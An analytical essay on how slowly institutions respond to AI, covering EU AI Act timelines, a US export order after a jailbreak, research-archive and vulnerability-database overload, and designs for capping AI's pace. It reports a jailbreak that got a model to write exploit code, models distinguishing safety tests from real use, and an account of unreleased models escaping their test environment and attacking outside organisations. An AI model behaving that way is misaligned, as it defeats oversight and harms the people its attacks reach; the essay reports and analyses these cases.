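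More than half of the 44 months was a two-year waiting period that lawmakers wrote into the Act. It gave companies time to prepare and the Commission time to hire, but nothing about the technology required that length. If the length of programming tasks that AI could complete kept tripling each year, it grew nearly twentyfold between the agreement on the text and the first day of enforcement.

A gap of that size matters less if officials can adjust the rules. For example, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law.

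The AI Office may still have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This is still a forecast of overload, because the office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

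### The postponed duties for high-risk systems

The high-risk rules were in the original proposal, but they will take effect last. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2026, lawmakers moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to late technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and to national governments' delays in setting up supervision. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, because officials needed more time to work through comments. Several countries had not yet chosen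 an enforcement body. The Act had created a great deal of secondary work, which the responsible bodies could not finish in time.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a rough comparison from a slower period.

| Rules | From proposal to entry into force | From proposal to enforceable duties |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (proposed in January 2012) | 52 months | 76 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 39 months | 63 months |
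| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 39 months | 79 months |

Lawmakers passed the AI Act a quarter faster than the GDPR, but its high-risk duties will take slightly longer to reach companies. Nobody has measured how much faster AI has changed than data processing did in the 2010s, but the exact figure makes little difference to the result. If AI has changed twice as fast, the lag elasticity e is about +0.06 for the high-risk rules and −0.27 for the general-purpose rules. If it has changed ten times as fast, the values are about +0.02 and −0.08. All four values are much closer to zero than to −1, the value at which the gap stops growing. However, two laws are a very small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the pace of the technology.

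The amendment itself moved much faster. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, on July 27, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers separated it from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would apply before the old deadline of August 2. It took effect six days before that deadline, while the rest of the package was still under negotiation. The same legislature can evidently work several times faster when it faces a legal deadline, although the amendment mainly gave everyone else more time.

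Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The lag is over seven years if counted from 2019, when the app DeepNude made fake nude pictures of women widely available, and about eleven months if counted from the turn of 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok posted large numbers of sexualized images of real people on the social network X.

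The ban includes a useful way to limit the gap. A company whose system could foreseeably produce such images needs adequate safeguards, and the preamble ties "adequate" to state-of-the-art measures. The required standard therefore rises as safeguards improve, much as US pensions rise with prices, without lawmakers having to amend the Act. Regulators and courts still have to decide what the state of the art is.

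### An export order three days after a release

American officials acted much faster in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend against cyberattacks. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone.

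Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 26, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

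The department could move quickly because it used a power it already had. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the tool, an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export license. Such a letter takes effect immediately, whereas a new regulation usually requires a public comment period. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter also had not needed other departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026).

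Existing powers remove the wait for new legislation, but they can't be the whole explanation, because senior officials still have to want to use them. The same bureau left other powers unused. In October 2025, four committee chairmen in Congress asked it to act on risky sectors such as undersea cables, and nine months later a member was still asking why it hadn't. The bureau had also added no one to its export blacklist since October, the longest gap since 2008.

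In this case they did. The White House had been working on AI security since April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model. The order also applied to only one company, which could switch its models off within hours because it controlled access to them. No government could have a model switched off this way once people had downloaded it.

### Whether the fast response was a good one

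The legal power was a poor fit for the case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners everywhere. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives only its answers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. A company that challenged the order in court on June 23 made a similar argument.

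People also disagree about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It also said that the government's testing center had examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, but if Anthropic's is right, the department spent two and a half weeks on a minor problem.

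The suspension led to a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. But the new filter also interrupts harmless programming requests more often than the old one. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order had shut out security specialists in allied countries. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

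The order has affected other companies as well. Ten days before it, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the original proposal was for 90 days and that the final text rules out mandatory licensing. But on June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

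The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now decides when companies may release their best models, without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank, which often criticizes the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but worries that a president could use the same method to punish opponents. Kessler gave the licensing description some support when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process.

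The administration reportedly finished the details of this system in early August, about four months after the Mythos announcement, but has not published them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an autumn follow-up to the think tank's article, lists basic points that remain unclear, including which models the system covers and who has access to the document. The government therefore saved time partly by skipping public comment and publication, which would have let outsiders find mistakes.

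A quick response to one model is also weak evidence of how the government would handle ten. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. The company is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks, which would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale would let officials deal with the worst cases first, which Miller called filtering.

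Each case may also take more work than before. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes it harder to test them reliably before release. If that continues, an agency with the same staff and budget could handle fewer cases.

### Software flaws and scientific papers

AI can also add to the work of institutions that don't regulate it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maintainers have to check the report and write a fix.

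One public database of security flaws was already falling behind before Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. The US standards agency NIST, which adds details such as severity to newly recorded flaws, said in March 2025 that it was again working at about its earlier speed. Its backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32 percent in 2024. This is an example of the simple queue with load above capacity, and a moderate increase in submissions was enough to cause it.

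The scientific paper archive arXiv responded to its overload by restricting submissions. In late 2025, it stopped accepting most computer science review articles that had not passed peer review. From October 1, 2026, it also limited each person to two submissions a month.

A limit of two papers affects only people who would have submitted more, and it does nothing about new submitters. arXiv introduced the new rule quickly but will need several more months of data to tell whether it works.

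### When the evidence takes longer than the technology

Universities face a different problem because AI companies change their products faster than researchers can study good teaching. In *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) compare chatbots with calculators. Handheld, scientific and graphing calculators arrived roughly ten years apart, so schools had time to adapt to each. Students are already using AI tools that may be out of date within a semester, before anyone has finished evaluating them.

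Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein propose organizing teaching reforms around approaches rather than particular tools, and letting departments run small inquiries instead of waiting for proven methods. For example, a course policy that asks students to explain their reasoning aloud might still work after several generations of chatbots. Like the EU's state-of-the-art clause, this narrows the gap without shortening the lag, because the policy needs fewer revisions. They tried their approach in workshops in one physics department, which illustrates the proposal but doesn't establish that it works.

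In other fields, nobody yet collects the information that would show a need to respond. Liu points out that statistics on industrial robots count the machines in factories but don't record whether they run on general AI models or which tasks they have taken from workers. A labor ministry that relies on such figures could take a long time to respond without any visible backlog.

### Institutions that use AI to work faster

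AI could also raise an institution's capacity, but measured results from public bodies are scarce and mixed. In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant for writing, searching and summarizing. The officials estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. Britain's business department ran its own trial of the same assistant and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, although measuring productivity was not the evaluation's main aim.

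A specialized tool did better on one step of policymaking. British officials used a program called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government reported that the sorting took about two hours and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, far less time than people would have needed to read all the responses. But the public still needs weeks to respond, and ministers still have to decide what to do. Saving a regulator two months of reading this way would shorten a seven-year rulemaking by about 2 percent.

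AI can also add to the work it is supposed to reduce. A company or campaign group can use it to write thousands of detailed objections, each of which officials may have to consider. If the agency uses AI too, its capacity and workload will rise together, and the wait for a decision may not get any shorter.

### Rough values of the lag elasticity

Only some of these cases allow even a rough estimate of how the time taken responds to faster change or heavier load.

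| Case | What changed | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 63 months, against 76 for the GDPR | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 months, against 76 for the GDPR | About zero |
| NIST's flaw database | Backlog grew when submissions rose by a third | Probably positive |
| US export order | Three days from release to order | No slower case to compare |
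| arXiv | New limits on submissions, but no figures for delays | Unknown |

The two European estimates fit the earlier evidence fairly well. The rules that the Commission enforces itself arrived somewhat sooner than the GDPR, while those that depended on technical standards and national authorities did not speed up. But the cases in the table measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

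The US system for examining models has existed for only six months and arXiv's cap for two, so it is too early to tell whether these institutions will keep up their speed, as busy aircraft plants did, or tire, as the hospital staff did. The EU's high-risk duties will not apply for another year, and lawmakers have already postponed them once, so even the 79-month figure could prove too low.

The slowest responses are missing from the table because they have not happened yet. For example, four years after ChatGPT's release, the US Congress has not passed a law on when companies may release their most capable models.

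## What a rule for pacing AI can take from past lags

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a post on the online forum LessWrong proposed a rule for pacing AI. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* set a limit on the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a tenfold increase, so 0.2 OOMs a year means growth of 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The limit would have covered every company and country until 2050. Companies did not follow it, but the argument for it shows what assumptions are needed to derive a limit on AI growth from a past lag.

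### From an adjustment time to a speed limit

A companion post a few days later gave the economic case:

1. An economy can adapt to new technology only up to some maximum rate.
2. Faster progress brings no extra benefit, because people gain from a technology only after prices, jobs and investment have adjusted to it.
3. Faster progress does bring extra harm, from mass unemployment and fraud up to a risk of human extinction.
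4. AI is progressing faster than the maximum rate, so people should slow it down.

One rough estimate is that an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to something like ChatGPT. It is an intuition based on how long students spend at university, how often people change jobs, how long outdated companies survive and how long large government projects take. OpenAI released GPT-4 only about three months after ChatGPT. On this argument, it could have delayed GPT-4 until between 2028 and 2033, and society would have gained just as much.

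To turn an adjustment time into a speed limit, someone must also decide how big a step society can absorb in that time. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* put the largest training runs of 2022 at about 10^24 calculations and GPT-4 at 2.8 × 10^25, a step of 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Spreading that step over five to ten years gives 0.14 to 0.29 OOMs a year, a range that includes 0.2. But the figure came from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, not from this calculation. The post gave no justification for it so that people with different reasons could all support it, as they had with the 2°C climate target.

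The durations behind the five-to-ten-year figure are also poor measures of a lag. If people change jobs every five to ten years, 10 to 20 percent of them do so in any one year. The author guessed that ChatGPT would eventually move about 10 percent of labor into different work. Ordinary job changes could cover that in a year or so if the right people moved and had the right skills. Often they would lack the skills, and the lag would then depend on how long retraining takes, which is hard to judge from the usual time between jobs.

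One commenter objected that economies adapt much more slowly than they could, because nobody forces them to hurry and it is cheaper to keep old equipment until it wears out. The commenter added that emerging economies adapt several times faster because they know what they are trying to catch up with. The author replied that an economy can absorb only shocks that arrive slowly enough. Countries that industrialized late could copy other countries' solutions along with the technology, but nobody has yet solved the problems that a new technology creates.

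In effect, the commenter argued that e is negative, and the author argued that it becomes positive beyond some pace. Neither had a measurement of e. Levy Yeyati's retraining model has since made the author's worry more precise, but its result depends on an assumed formula.

Commenters also pointed out that companies can skip generations of a technology, as poor countries skipped landlines for mobile phones. A company adopting AI in 2024 would not install GPT-2 first. Doubling the number of models therefore doesn't double the number of adjustments a company has to make. The argument is convincing for buyers of AI but less so for regulators, because a model on the market for only three months can still do harm.

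### Compute growth since 2023

The 2023 post estimated that training compute was growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth since 2020 at 0.7, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. That is roughly 80 times the rule's limit for 2026, and the rule would not have allowed it until mid-2035. Even a run of 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would have had to wait until 2027.

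Compute is also an incomplete measure of pace, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the compute needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of how well a model predicts text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 0.4 OOMs a year. The 2023 rule would have counted such savings against the limit. At that rate they would be twice the yearly allowance, so companies would have to shrink their largest training runs by nearly 40 percent every year. A limit on raw compute would ignore the savings and slow progress much less. But the factor of 700 comes from matching one old model, and the savings for the newest models may be different.

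Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, gives yet another figure for the pace of AI. The best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem before answering. Training compute grew fivefold a year throughout. Someone who wants to halve the pace of AI therefore has to choose how to measure it, and that choice could matter as much as the size of the slowdown.

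### What the main positions assume about lags

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a fixed lag because people and institutional schedules don't speed up with technology. It also gives a reason to worry about decisions that do speed up. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if the government had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

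MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparation, and do not conclude that governments need a cap. They suggest starting early on institutions for new problems (such as property claims in space), building AI tools that help people make decisions, and removing rules that make it hard for governments to use AI. In the formula for the lag, preparation lowers L0, the lag at the old pace. Halving L0 halves the gap whatever the value of e, so preparation has a more predictable effect than pacing. But people can prepare only for problems they foresee.

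The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that institutions change slowly but draw a nearly opposite conclusion. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

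An update is more open to slowing down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but still expect human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than capability does. They criticize people who treat institutions as fixed. For example, skeptics often reply to predictions of rapid cures by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question should be whether drug testing can become faster, and so how much of the lag is fixed.

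If they are right, many institutions have to keep up with how fast AI is adopted rather than how fast its capabilities improve. A labor ministry has little to do until employers start using a model, so a cap on training compute might delay benefits without reducing the ministry's workload much. But some harms can occur before a model is adopted. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, report that in July 2026, models OpenAI had not released to the public broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

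Amodei is most concerned about this kind of danger. In his September essay, he argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as their developers intend could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate, but his main argument is that research and safeguards need time.

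In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using that model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei does not derive this range from any historical lag in the passage that proposes it. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

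Sixty to ninety days is far too short for a legislature to act. Even the EU's fast-tracked amendment to the AI Act took 250 days. Testers and safety researchers could do useful work within sixty to ninety days, and so could an agency that already had the power to act, as the Commerce Department did in June.

The wait would also slow AI more when companies are moving faster. If every model must wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build the next, companies can go through only four to six such generations a year. That limit would matter little while each generation takes several months anyway, but it would matter a great deal if new models began to appear daily, which the policy writer Samuel Hammond projected for January 2027 by extending the trend in release dates. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a collection of reactions from August 2026, quotes his argument that human delays used to create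 a buffer between models automatically and that companies may now have to create one on purpose.

Critics who want a slower pace think the proposed buffer is too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14 days for each of six model generations totals 84 days, which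 he considers hopelessly inadequate.

These estimates differ mainly because people disagree about what has to happen during the extra time. Testing a finished model takes weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent one. Averaging how long agencies took to regulate cars or silica dust can't resolve that disagreement.

### How the permitted pace depends on the lag elasticity

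Past lags are more relevant to problems that institutions have to handle, such as regulating products or retraining workers. Suppose a government concludes that society could bear twice today's gap. The pace it can allow depends entirely on how the lag responds:

- If the lag is fixed, the gap grows in proportion to the pace, so the pace can double.
- If the institution behaves like the shops in the menu-cost model (the 2/3 result), the gap grows only as the cube root of the pace, so the pace can rise eightfold.
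- If the institution behaves like the simple queue and is now at half its capacity, the gap is proportional to load / (capacity − load). That ratio is now 1. It reaches 2 when the load is two-thirds of capacity, so the pace can rise by only a third.

The same formulas show how much the pace would have to fall to halve the gap.

| How the lag responds | Pace that doubles the gap | Pace that halves the gap |
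|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 2 times today's | 1/2 of today's |
| The 2/3 result | 8 times today's | 1/8 of today's |
| Queue at half capacity | 1.33 times today's | 2/3 of today's |

Measured in training compute, today's pace of 0.7 OOMs a year could rise to 1.4, to 5.6 or to 0.93. At 5.6, training runs would grow about 400,000-fold every year. Nobody could build the chips for that, and it is far outside any range in which researchers have tested the 2/3 result. The formula should not be extended that far, and nobody should consider 5.6 as a possible pace.

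The order reverses when the government wants to shrink the gap. An institution that works like a queue can handle the least acceleration, but a slowdown shrinks its gap the most, especially near capacity. At 90 percent of capacity, raising the pace by about 5 percent doubles the gap, and lowering it by about 9 percent halves it. A slowdown helps much less if the institution would have adapted quickly under pressure.

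A government that doesn't know which case applies therefore can't just choose the cautious number. It could let the pace rise by no more than a third if it wanted to be sure the gap wouldn't double, and it would have to cut the pace by seven-eighths to be sure of halving the gap. Before choosing, it would help most to know how close the relevant institutions are to capacity, which some of them, such as benefits offices and testing agencies, could measure now.

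### Why a slower pace can lengthen the lag

Lucas's critique implies that a pacing rule would itself change future lags. Under the 2/3 result, halving the pace makes the lag 1.59 times as long, because each update becomes less urgent. The gap therefore falls only to 0.79 of its old size, while a government that assumed a fixed lag would expect it to fall to half.

Suppose this government wants to cut the gap from ten units to five. The lag is ten years, so it divides five units by ten years and sets the pace at half a unit a year. When it finds that the lag has lengthened, it divides five units by the new lag and lowers the pace again.

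| Stage | Pace (units a year) | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 years | 10 units |
| After the first cut | 0.5 | 15.9 years | 7.9 units |
| After the second cut | 0.31 | 21.6 years | 6.8 units |
| After the third cut | 0.23 | 26.5 years | 6.1 units |
| Eventually | 0.125 | 40 years | 5 units |

The government eventually gets close to its target, but only after slowing the technology to an eighth of its original pace. With each new measurement, institutions seem even slower than the government had thought. In practice it would never finish, because observing the first new lag would take about 16 years. If e were −1, the gap would not shrink, and the government would keep halving the pace forever.

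The longer lag saves the institution some work. In the cost model behind the 2/3 result, halving the pace of change cuts the combined cost of updates and mismatch by 37 percent, and the institution takes part of that benefit as less work rather than a smaller gap. This is sensible if the remaining gap mostly causes paperwork and confusion, but if it could cause a catastrophe the institution hasn't allowed for, the public would want the whole benefit to go toward closing the gap.

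With an overloaded queue, by contrast, a cap based on the old lag can be stricter than necessary. If the office at half capacity receives half as many cases, its lag falls by a third and the gap falls to a third of its old size.

A government could try to keep the lag from growing by attaching deadlines to the extra time, since an approaching deadline sped up the EU's amendment. But deadlines may also make decisions worse, as disputed evidence on FDA drug approvals suggests.

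### Three designs for a cap

A government could cap the pace of AI based on the full length of a past lag (a *fixed cap*), only the parts of that lag that people can't shorten (a *calendar cap*), or how well institutions are coping at the time (a *backlog cap*).

The earlier example of a ten-year lag, with two fixed years and eight chosen ones, shows how they differ. The chosen part shrinks in proportion as the pace rises, so it always adds eight units to the gap. The fixed part adds 2 × pace, which makes the whole gap 2 × pace + 8. Suppose society can bear a gap of 20 units.

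| Design | Calculation | Pace allowed | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 20 units / 10 years | 2 units a year | 12 units |
| Calendar cap | 20 units / 2 years | 10 units a year | 28 units |
| Backlog cap | Adjusted until the gap is 20 units | 6 units a year | 20 units |

The backlog cap gives the right answer here because the example assumes perfect measurement and plenty of time to adjust, neither of which real officials would have.

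### A fixed cap from past lags

The 2023 rule is a fixed cap. It is easy to understand, and an inspector could in principle check it by counting chips and hours. Companies would also know years ahead what they would be allowed to train.

The main objection to a fixed cap is that it has no way to correct a mistake. If institutions could adapt in three years instead of ten, the public would lose benefits for no reason, and nothing in the rule would reveal it. If faster change overwhelmed institutions, the cap could be too loose, but it would still not change. As the example shows, a cap can be wrong even if the past lag behind it was measured perfectly.

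A fixed cap can also become harder to enforce every year. One commenter on the 2023 rule wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than computing power in general, because otherwise unused capacity would build up and let a single rule-breaker jump far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 0.4 OOMs a year. If the cap grew by 0.2 OOMs a year, the share of a quarter's new chips needed for the largest legal training run would fall by 90% in five years.

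People can also game the limit's starting point. If the limit starts from whatever companies have reached when negotiations end, anyone who wants a loose limit has a reason to delay the talks. The 2023 post avoided this by starting from January 1, 2022, but that put GPT-4 over the limit until 2029. A commenter objected that everyone who had not built such a model would have to accept second-class status for six years, which made agreement much less likely.

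Another commenter suggested limiting how much AI could improve each year on a basket of tests, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. This would limit gains from better algorithms as well as from bigger training runs. But the commenter soon noticed that companies could respond by moving into kinds of work the basket did not cover. The rule's author liked the idea but preferred to limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust that limit.

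### A calendar cap from the parts nobody can shorten

A calendar cap uses only the fixed parts of a lag, such as notice periods and professional training, so it avoids most of Lucas's critique. It fits some tasks well. If testers need two months to watch for a certain kind of failure in a new model, more money won't let them finish in two weeks.

But a calendar cap can show only that a pace is too fast, not that it is safe, because it treats every other step as if it took no time. In the example above, it allows ten units of change a year, which leaves a gap 40 percent larger than society can bear. The error could be much worse for an institution with a backlog. OSHA's two-month notice periods, for example, would suggest that the agency could keep up with almost any pace of change.

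The list of fixed steps is also partly a political choice. Lawmakers chose the EU's two-year waiting period for general-purpose models, for example. If the pace of AI depended on such periods, legislators who wanted slower AI could lengthen them without saying so. Companies would have a reason to lobby against comment periods and safety monitoring, because removing any safeguard would raise the cap. Limiting the list to biological and physical processes would make it harder to manipulate, but would leave out most of what slows institutions down.

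### A backlog cap that responds to measured load

A backlog cap does not need an estimate of e. Officials would watch how long finished models wait for safety tests, how many serious incidents nobody has investigated, and how many reported software flaws have no fix. They would allow faster progress when these numbers were low and require slower progress when they rose. The War Production Board's planners did something similar in the feasibility dispute of 1942.

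The most serious objection is that a backlog is a late warning. Suppose an agency can review ten models a year, and submissions start at five a year and double annually. A backlog appears after one year and reaches five models about a year later. If the agency then takes another year to lower the cap, the backlog grows to about 25 models. Even if submissions then fall immediately to five a year, the agency needs five years to clear the backlog.

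Watching arrivals instead would help a great deal. If the agency starts to lower the cap when arrivals reach 80 percent of its capacity, and again takes a year to do so, the backlog at the end of that year is only about two models. To do this, the agency needs an honest estimate of its capacity, for example from reviewers' idle time.

A government can get even earlier notice by tracking data center construction. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centers take about two years to build, so much of the next increase in compute is visible in advance. Tracking construction would not reveal better algorithms.

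Some failures never create a backlog. Hammond pointed out in August that METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, could not evaluate models beyond about 13 hours. When a model is too capable for the test, the testers fail to learn what it can do, but this adds nothing to a queue. Hazards that nobody has reported are also missing from the count. The cap would need a separate trigger for when tests stop producing useful results. Otherwise, companies could speed up just as their models became impossible to assess.

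Companies and opponents of AI would also have reasons to manipulate the count. Companies might combine several models in one application, or press an agency to close cases quickly. Opponents could file thousands of complaints, perhaps with AI's help, to make the agency look overwhelmed. The agency might welcome a long backlog if it brought a bigger budget. An independent auditor could check a sample of closed cases for quality, though this would add to the work.

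Unlike the other designs, a backlog cap would give companies that want to move faster a reason to support funding for a larger, better reviewing agency. Drug companies already pay the FDA for faster reviews. But an agency that depends on such fees may come to put speed ahead of the quality of its decisions.

Setting thresholds in advance could remove some of the delay in acting on a warning. Fist and Khan ask how long policymakers would have to decide if AI keeps improving exponentially, and propose identifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, then moving people and computing power away from that research once it becomes necessary. Officials would then have to argue only about whether AI had crossed a threshold. They would still have to notice the crossing in time, and they might set the threshold in the wrong place.

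Fist and Khan would move some of those resources into spreading existing AI through the economy, so that society keeps most of the benefits. This could mean less work for the people who test frontier models but more for courts, employers and benefits offices, which deal with AI only once others use it. A backlog cap that counted only models awaiting tests would not include that extra work.
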